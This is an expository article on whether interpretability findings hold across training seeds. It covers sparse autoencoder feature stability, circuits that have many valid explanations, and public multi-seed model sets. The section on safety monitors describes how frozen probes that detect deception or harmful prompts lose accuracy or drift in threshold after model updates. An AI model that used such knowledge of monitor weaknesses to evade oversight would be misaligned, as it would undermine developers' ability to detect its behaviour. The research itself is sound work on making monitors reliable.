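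When the same model is trained with different seeds, heads with a given role tend to appear at a similar depth, but often not in the same layer. Individual heads recur least. Two runs may each have an induction head, but the seed can affect which head it is, how many others help perform the same role, and how long it keeps that role.

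## Does the disagreement come from the network or from the tool that reads it?

In the comparisons of attention heads, researchers retrained the language model for every seed, so a difference between two runs could be a real difference between two networks. Researchers can also keep one trained network and repeat only the analysis, with a new seed or new settings for the tool. If the two analyses disagree, the network can't be the reason, because it is the same both times.

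Studies that retrain the network and the tool together cannot separate the disagreement each one causes. For example, if sparse autoencoders trained on two different networks share 35% of their features, but two trained on the same network share only 40%, most of the disagreement between the first pair comes from the autoencoders. Several studies have measured the tool's effect alone by holding the network fixed.

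### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activations of one layer as a sum of a few features from a large collection, called its dictionary. Let x be the list of activations for one token. The SAE computes

x̂ = D TopK(Ex + e) + d

Each row of the matrix E produces one feature's score for this token, and e adjusts the scores. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is the direction that one feature adds to the result, in proportion to its score, and d is a constant. Training adjusts E, D, e and d to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂, often over billions of tokens, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. An older design, the ReLU SAE, replaces the limit k with a penalty on the sum of the scores, which pushes most of them to zero.

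A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained only to reconstruct activations accurately from few active features. If several dictionaries do this about equally well, the SAE has near-degenerate solutions of its own, and its seed can determine which one it learns.

### Changing only the seed of the tool

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that saw the same activations in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they matched the features before comparing them:

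1. Pair every feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, so that the average cosine similarity between their rows of E is as high as possible.
2. Make a second pairing in the same way from the columns of D.
3. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. The cosine similarities formed a high cluster and a low cluster, so these low figures are not mainly due to the exact cutoff. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, also dropped the cutoff in an earlier post. With 131,000-feature dictionaries for Pythia-160M, the two pairings still gave different partners to more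 than 30% of the features.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the same Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. So some features recur reliably while others almost never do.

Features that don't recur can still be meaningful. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description predicted which texts would activate the feature with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The feature's assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and an unrelated description. Features that appeared with more seeds had better descriptions on average, but a single SAE will probably lack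 some features that another seed would have produced.

Using the same seed can also create agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, had started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched features between neighboring layers in that collection, and their success probably depended on the shared seed.

### Which dictionaries are repeatable

Two runs are not enough to distinguish a feature that always recurs from one that recurs half the time. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a close match, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between columns of D. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They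 call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and a match did not also have to agree on the rows of E. This method also lets several features share a match, but requiring a different partner for each feature gave almost the same result.

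Gerasimov and colleagues then compared several types of SAE on the same layer. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature, and a hierarchical TopK SAE trains one dictionary to work with several values of k.

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
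| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The most repeatable type reconstructed the activations least accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU SAEs and less with larger values of k. In their experiments, overlap fell as dictionaries grew, which may explain why earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 reported more than 90% overlap. Longer training increased overlap, but only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

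The amount of training data also affects how many features recur. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on activations from 500 million tokens. For one SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so accurate reconstruction is a poor sign that the features would recur.

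Without the cutoff, the two pairings agreed on a partner for 67% of the features even at 5 million tokens. But such partners can have little in common. In one pair, the first feature responded to medical words and the second mostly to mathematical expressions and code. The results may also overstate how well independent seeds would agree. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights.

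Ghosh and colleagues also proved that dictionaries trained on smaller and larger samples converge to the same features as both samples grow. The proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its features, and that training finds it. Either assumption could fail, and Paulo and Belrose think the second does, because the SAE's loss has many local minima.

### Different features in the same subspace

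To find out how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the SAE's sum and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one. The unstable features were therefore active more often in total (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%), but deleting them barely changed the reconstruction, while deleting the stable ones made it clearly worse. The same was true of GPT-2's next-token predictions when the researchers fed the altered reconstruction back into the model.

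Many unstable features responded to spelling, for example, to words containing "cran", while stable features more often responded to phrases such as "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones.

A feature can fail to recur because another dictionary divides up the same part of activation space differently. Suppose activations vary in all directions within a three-dimensional subspace. An SAE can reconstruct them exactly with six features, one in each direction along three perpendicular axes, with three features active at a time. Axes along (2, 2, −1), (−1, 2, 2) and (2, −1, 2) work just as well as the ordinary axes. But the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67. With a cutoff of 0.7, the two dictionaries share no features even though they cover the same subspace.

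Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that this happens in GPT-2. The main directions of the unstable features in one dictionary captured the unstable features of other dictionaries nearly as well as their own. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable features in one dictionary also worked about as well on another. However, by one measure, the unstable features spread over 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Two subspaces as large as those of the unstable features would overlap a good deal by chance.

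They also created artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Ambiguity within a subspace is enough to make features unstable, though the researchers acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

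Agreement between runs can also help build a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary on about 2 million tokens. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed the activations almost as well. It scored slightly higher on two benchmarks and slightly lower on two others. The brief training made some features less reproducible again, which suggests that the unstable directions help reconstruction a little.

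### A control with an untrained network

A feature might recur because of the text or the SAE's objective, even if GPT-2 had learned nothing that corresponds to it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, and most features were unstable. So most of the stability in the original experiment depended on what GPT-2 had learned.

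The automatic descriptions were much less informative, because even features from the random network could get descriptions that accurately predicted when they would be active. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a feature can track a word that the network has learned nothing about. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a feature plays any part in a trained network's computation.

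Repeatability is not enough either. A tool that ignored the network and always returned the same list of features would be perfectly repeatable.

### Consistency or faithfulness

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of pieces, each of which reads one direction from the input and writes one direction to the output. Training aims for pieces such that only a few are necessary for any given token, and removing any combination of the others leaves the network's output nearly unchanged. To make the output robust to these removals, training keeps searching for the combination whose removal would change it most. In a language model with 67 million weights, the method used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were necessary for a given token.

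They then compared decompositions of the same network run with different seeds. For each item in one run, they found the most similar item in another, then averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The features of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to several later layers.

| Method | Average best match |
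|---|---|
| Transcoders trained to copy each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained the same way | 0.61 |
| Weight pieces, direction read | 0.52 |
| Weight pieces, direction written | 0.48 |
| Transcoders trained to preserve the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained to preserve the final output | 0.35 |
| Weight pieces before training, either direction | 0.13 |

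The training objective affected consistency more than the choice between weights and activations did. Transcoders went from the most consistent method to one of the least consistent when they only had to preserve the final output, presumably because this objective constrains the intermediate layers less.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these scores matter, because a network might have many decompositions that correctly describe its computation. Two seeds could then disagree without either being wrong. Other things being equal, the researchers would prefer consistent results, but they care more that a decomposition is faithful to how the network works. In a faithful decomposition, the pieces marked as necessary reproduce the output no matter which of the other pieces are removed.

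Their own decomposition only partly passes this test. They measured how far the output moved from the original with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 40.2 after 320 steps. They argue that complete robustness isn't necessary, but they expect that decompositions can be made much more robust. Until they are, it is hard to tell whether decompositions from different seeds are equally correct or wrong in different ways.

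The method is more consistent in how many pieces it uses. When the researchers increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the features they were given and often split one feature into several.

### Many circuits in one small network

Even an analysis with no randomness can leave several possible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. It had two inputs (A and B), two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Its task was to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

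They first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network in every possible combination, and found 85 that still gave the right answer every time. They then tried to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent descriptions per circuit.

They also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. One algorithm computes A OR B and NOT (A AND B), then joins the two results with AND. Another computes A AND NOT B and B AND NOT A, then joins them with OR. To test whether a network follows such an algorithm, researchers swap activations between inputs:

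1. Choose neurons that might hold an intermediate result, such as A OR B.
2. Run the network on one input, say (0, 0), but give those neurons the activations they have for another input, say (1, 0).
3. Make the same change in the algorithm. A OR B changes from 0 to 1 and NOT (A AND B) is still 1, so the output should change from 0 to 1.
4. Check whether the network's output changes in the same way.

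Both algorithms passed this test perfectly. Together, they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single harmless connection count as two. The network also had only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so there were few ways to tell explanations apart. But the two algorithms do compute different intermediate results, and the usual test could not rule out either one.

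Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models have far more neurons but also perform far more tasks, so it is unclear which effect would dominate. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

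### New prompts and settings, new circuits

A language model has too many possible circuits to check them all, so researchers estimate one from a sample of prompts. They typically pair each prompt with an altered version, such as one with a different name. They run the model on the original prompt, but replace the signal along one connection with the signal from the altered prompt, and record how much the answer changes. They average this change over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects.

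Small differences in these averages can produce very different circuits. Suppose 50 connections clearly matter, and another 100 have scores so close to the cutoff that a random half of them pass it in each sample of prompts. Each circuit then has 100 connections. Two circuits share about 75 and together contain about 125 distinct connections, so their overlap is about 75/125, or 60%, even though the scores have hardly changed.

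Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable such circuits are on three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion weights. They resampled the original prompts 100 times, with repeats allowed, and found a circuit from each sample. They also paraphrased the prompts, altered them in other ways, and changed settings such as whether to combine scores by mean or median. The circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes.

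Part of this instability comes from the tool. Replacing signals one connection at a time is slow, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients. In GPT-2, these estimates varied more between prompts, relative to their size, than the exact scores did. But Méloux and colleagues found that even the exact scores varied a lot. The exact score for a given pair of prompts is always the same, so this variation must come from the model relying on different connections for different prompts. A circuit built from averages may therefore not describe any single prompt well. Using more prompts would make the averages more precise but would not remove the differences caused by the settings.

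Circuits with few connections in common could still carry out the same computation. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* found small sets of directions that were sufficient for one task and partly agreed across six models. That study compared different models, so it does not show whether differing circuits from a single model share such a core. Measuring how much their connections overlap cannot show this either.

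### One explanation or several

Méloux and colleagues describe two replies to these results. The first is to keep looking for a unique explanation, with stricter criteria. Choosing the simplest circuit is not enough, because an explanation with one neuron fewer is not necessarily more accurate. A stricter criterion would require an explanation to account for all the network's activity and to show why any omitted parts don't matter. Bushnaq and colleagues move toward this by requiring that unused pieces be removable in any combination. Extra measurements can also help, as measuring the inputs to the hidden neurons did in the dispute over group multiplication.

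The second reply is to accept several explanations if each correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics are a precedent from physics, since they describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On this view, researchers should state the purpose of an explanation and judge it by how well it serves that purpose.

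But an explanation can correctly predict the effects of interventions and still misdescribe how the network normally works. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute in which critics argued that an intervention might succeed by activating a normally dormant pathway. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still helped predict and control the model. Both sides can be right, because they want different things from an explanation. Two explanations that pass the same tests may also predict different results for an intervention that nobody has tried. With a fixed network, researchers can try it and reject whichever explanation fails.

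The second reply suits some uses of SAEs better than others. Someone who uses a feature to change a model's behavior can accept that another dictionary would divide the activations differently. But some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model so that they could verify, for example, that it will never lie. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. If an SAE contains no feature for deception, the model may still represent deception, and an SAE trained from another seed might find it.

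## How should an interpretability finding be tested across training runs?

A claim such as "models trained this way use this circuit" needs evidence from several training runs, because it also covers runs that nobody has examined. Tests on a single set of weights can settle the narrower claim that "this deployed model uses this circuit". Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish an artifact, which is one trained model, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, data, initialization method and loss.

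Researchers can easily word a finding about one trained model so specifically that it could never hold for the training procedure in general. Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M link adjectives to their nouns. Heads in a layer are interchangeable, so other heads could do this in another run. The claim that some heads in the middle layers do it could be true of other runs.

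### A safety monitor after an update

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have turned probes from diagnostic tools into safety monitors that detect deception, for example. A developer who tests such a monitor on the deployed model doesn't need a second training run to trust the result. But developers keep updating their models, and each update produces a different model from the one they tested.

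In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models, froze the probes, and updated the models in twelve ways. Duan measured each probe's AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example, such as a harmful prompt, higher than a random negative one. Quantization, which stores numbers less precisely, lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually survived but moved to a different direction in the activations.

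A stable AUC does not guarantee that a monitor still works as intended, because the monitor also depends on a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any case.

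A uniform shift in the scores can have this effect. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and 1% of them exceed the threshold. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, about 15% of harmless prompts will exceed it. The harmful prompts' scores rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same. Shire and Kim could restore the intended rate by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, without new labels.

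Duan's updates all started from the weights on which the probes had been trained. Retraining from a new seed is a larger change. The new model may represent the same feature in a different direction, so the developer should expect to train and test a new probe.

### A procedure for testing across runs

For a claim about a training procedure, the earlier results suggest these steps:

1. State what should recur. It could be an algorithm, a head's role, its layer or the time it forms (Trott's axes of correspondence cover most of these). "Every run develops an induction head" and "every run develops one in layer 4" need separate tests.
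2. Vary the network's seed and the tool's seed separately. With three networks and three SAE seeds for each, differences between analyses of the same network measure the tool's share of the disagreement. The nine analyses still cover only three networks.
3. Choose the rule for matching components, including any cutoff, before examining the new runs. Otherwise it is easy to find something similar in each run and adjust the definition to fit.
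4. Repeat the analysis on random components of the trained network and on an untrained network. If the finding appears there too, training may not have produced it.
5. Report the result for every run, including failures and any runs left out. An average can hide two clusters of outcomes.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) follows much of this procedure. To find induction heads, Xu measured how much attention each head gave to the right earlier token. A head counted as part of the circuit if that token got at least 50 times the attention it would get from an even split over the text, which is about 20% of the head's attention in a 256-token text. Xu set this cutoff on one model and applied it unchanged to others.

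Xu then removed the selected heads and, as a control, the same number of random heads from the same layers. The most thorough test used six seeds of a model with 51 million weights that had to recall a code word from earlier in a text. All six learned the task, but with different heads. In one run, removing four heads reduced accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. The evidence from three larger models is weaker because they scored only 1% to 5% on the artificial induction test before any heads were removed.

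Shire and Kim's study is a good example of complete reporting. They list the outcomes of all 107 predictions they registered, including the failures. They also break down one of the successes, a formula for the change in the false-alarm rate. It was accurate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases, but in only 77.3% of the 22 where the rate really changed.

Whether it is reasonable to leave out runs depends on the question. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, excluded Pythia runs with unusually high loss, which left six of the ten seeds at the smallest model size. They were measuring disagreement between comparable models. Someone measuring how often a circuit forms would need to keep the four excluded runs, because the training procedure produces failed runs too.

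To test whether a change to a model has an effect, Sellam and colleagues recommend applying it to every seed and comparing each model with its own unchanged version. Suppose three seeds score 60, 70 and 80 before the change and 62, 72 and 82 after it. The paired differences are all 2 points, but the 10-point gaps between seeds would obscure this effect in a comparison of the two group averages. To estimate the remaining uncertainty, Sellam and colleagues repeatedly draw random samples of both the seeds and the test examples, with repeats allowed, and recompute the result each time.

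### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a finding occurs in a fraction p of all runs of some training procedure. The chance that it occurs in all of n independent runs is pⁿ. If it did occur in all n, the one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value for which that chance is 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For three runs, the lower bound is 37%, because a finding that occurs in only 37% of runs would still appear in all three about one time in twenty. The true rate may well be much higher, but three runs are too few to show that. The last column gives the bound when one run lacks the finding.

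| Runs | Found in every run | Found in all but one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 29 | 90% | 85% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

A lower bound of 90% on the success rate requires 29 successes in a row, or 46 runs if one of them fails. Trott found previous-token heads in all nine seeds at each model size, which gives a bound of 72% per size. Pooling the 36 runs would raise the bound to 92%, but this assumes the rate is the same at every size. The bound also applies only to the procedure that produced the runs, so a result from ten seeds at one learning rate may not hold at another.

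The formula multiplies probabilities, so it requires independent runs. Suppose that whether a circuit forms depends only on the initial weights, and that half of all initializations produce it. If ten runs have independent initial weights, the chance that all of them form the circuit is about one in a thousand. If they share their initial weights and differ only in data order, the chance is one in two, so the ten runs provide no more evidence about the effect of initialization than a single run does. Sharing a data order causes the same problem if the outcome depends on the order of the examples.

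Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much diversity is lost when runs share the early part of training. They trained small language models that read text one byte at a time, made copies partway through, and gave each copy the remaining data in a different order. They measured disagreement by how much averaging the models' predictions (strictly, their log probabilities) lowered the loss. The share of disagreement lost, compared with fully independent runs, was about

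0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training that the copies shared. Sharing the first tenth removed about 31% of the disagreement, and sharing half removed about 63%. Several fine-tuned versions of one model are therefore a poor substitute for separate pretraining runs.

Sharing only the data order seems to matter much less for average predictions. Models that differed in both initial weights and data order disagreed about 4% more than models that differed in initial weights alone. Data order could still matter more for some circuits, since a circuit may affect few predictions.

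### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

Working out the algorithm in every run by hand would be very slow. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks follow the same algorithm without describing it. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they sample some:

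1. Find the circuit that each network uses for the task.
2. Make variants of networks A and B by altering components outside their circuits. These changes should leave the algorithm intact.
3. Check whether two variants of A have more similar representations than a variant of A and a variant of B. The measure of similarity is how well a linear map predicts each representation from the other.
4. Make the same comparison starting from B, then repeat everything with new variants.

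If both networks follow the same algorithm, a variant of A should be as close to B's variants as to A's own, so each comparison is like a coin toss. If s is the number of comparisons won by variants of the same network in n rounds of two comparisons, the score, called congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|

With 100 rounds, there are 200 comparisons. Congruity is 0.9 if variants of the same network win 110 of them, and 0.1 if they win 190.

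Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected broader similarities between algorithms.

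Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, where earlier studies had found a somewhat different circuit in each family. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the two families. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the researchers are unsure why.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the two families also differ in training data and architecture. It also does not vary the seed. Variants made from one network keep its original circuit, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble a separately trained network that follows the same algorithm. Two seeds could therefore have low congruity even if they follow the same algorithm. The high scores between Pythia models of different sizes suggest that this problem is not always severe,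 but a set of seeds with known algorithms would be a better test.

The method also depends on finding the right circuit first, and Méloux and colleagues showed how unstable circuits can be. According to Sun and Toneva's theory, the method can also fail when networks with the same algorithm have very different representations, or when networks with different algorithms happen to have similar ones. Even a correct match shows only that the interpretations agree, so someone still has to work out the algorithm in at least one of the networks.

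### Explaining a structure through its training

Counting how often a circuit appears does not explain why it appears. Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI should explain how training produces a structure, because such an explanation can apply to every model trained the same way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* finds that interpretability has focused more on describing mechanisms than on explaining how they form. Training history can also help researchers analyze a finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests comparing checkpoints to decide between competing explanations of the same behavior.

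Researchers who study only the finished model can find a real, easily described feature and miss that it is left over from early training. Biderman and colleagues discuss one such case. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to a single class, such as one kind of animal, which made them look promising for interpretation. Later work found that these neurons harmed performance and traced them to an early stage of training.

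The strongest test is to intervene on training. Angelica Chen and colleagues found that language models suddenly developed an internal structure that tracked syntax, and their grammatical abilities improved soon afterward. The researchers then changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it led to the improvement, which is why Biderman and colleagues cite the work. Two events that always occur in the same order across seeds might still have a common cause. Changing one of them helps rule this out, provided the intervention doesn't directly affect the other. Using the same seeds for training with and without the intervention would make the comparison more precise.

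Biderman and colleagues measure progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting what a training run will produce, redirecting it while it is under way, and designing training to produce a chosen property. Prediction already works well for loss. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one of a large set of open models, reports that a forecast registered in advance for a run with 25 billion weights came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less computation than the run. But an accurate forecast of the loss does not show which of many near-degenerate solutions a run will reach. Biderman and colleagues also warn that a fitted curve can predict a property without explaining it.

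### Cost, single runs and case studies

The most practical objection is the amount of compute required. Sellam and colleagues estimate that each of their BERT runs took about 1,728 hours of time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Twenty-nine runs would take about 50,000 hours, and BERT is tiny by current standards.

One compromise is to repeat only the most important experiment. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training on artificial symbol sequences before ordinary text improves language models. The researchers ran most experiments once but used three seeds for the setting that mattered most to their conclusions, a model with 3 billion weights. The average gain was consistent across seeds, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested either a small harm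 or a small benefit. Three runs can expose an unreliable result, but they are too few to establish a high success rate.

The largest models are usually trained only once, and outsiders can't repeat the run. Trott accepts this and adds that released models are not a representative sample of possible models, but he argues that a question can be important even when it is hard to answer. Researchers can still test a finding on smaller models with several seeds, then check whether it holds in the one large model. This makes a general claim more plausible, but it doesn't measure how often the finding would recur across runs at the larger size.

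Another objection is that automated tools may soon analyze every new model directly, which would make generalization less necessary. Trott answers that researchers would still need a theory to describe how the models resemble one another. But the objection seems right for someone auditing a single model with a reliable tool, because direct evidence about the deployed model is better than an inference from related models.

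A careful case study can also be more useful than a shallow survey of many seeds. One network is enough to prove that a mechanism is possible or to refute a claim that all networks work differently. A case study can also supply the hypothesis for a later survey. Researchers could look for the Clock in hundreds of networks only because Nanda and colleagues had first reverse-engineered one. But it is a mistake to present a result from one network as a result about all of them.

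### Public models with several seeds

As of late 2026, these are the main public sets of language models that researchers can use for such tests without pretraining their own. The last column gives the lower bound for a finding that appears in every run of one model size.

| Set | Sizes (weights) | Runs per size | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | One size of BERT | 25 | 89% |
| Mistral GPT-2 models | 124 million and 355 million | 5 | 55% |
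| PolyPythias, with the original Pythia runs | 14 million to 410 million | 10 | 74% |
| DataDecide | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 3 | 37% |
| Marin Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 3 | 37% |

The sets with the most seeds contain only small models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights, but its developers had not released them by 2025. PolyPythias is the most useful set for studying training over time because it has 154 checkpoints for each run. MultiBERTs has intermediate checkpoints for only five of its 25 runs.

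Researchers should check how the runs differ before treating them as independent. PolyPythias cannot separate the effects of initial weights and training batches, because the two vary together from run to run. Tang and colleagues also found repeated initialization seeds in some published Pythia models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded a pair of Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights from their main analysis, partly because one had no model card.

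Findings about safety behavior need an additional step because the Delphi models, the largest in the table, have had no instruction tuning or safety training. To test whether a circuit for refusing harmful requests recurs across their seeds, researchers would first have to give every run the same safety training.
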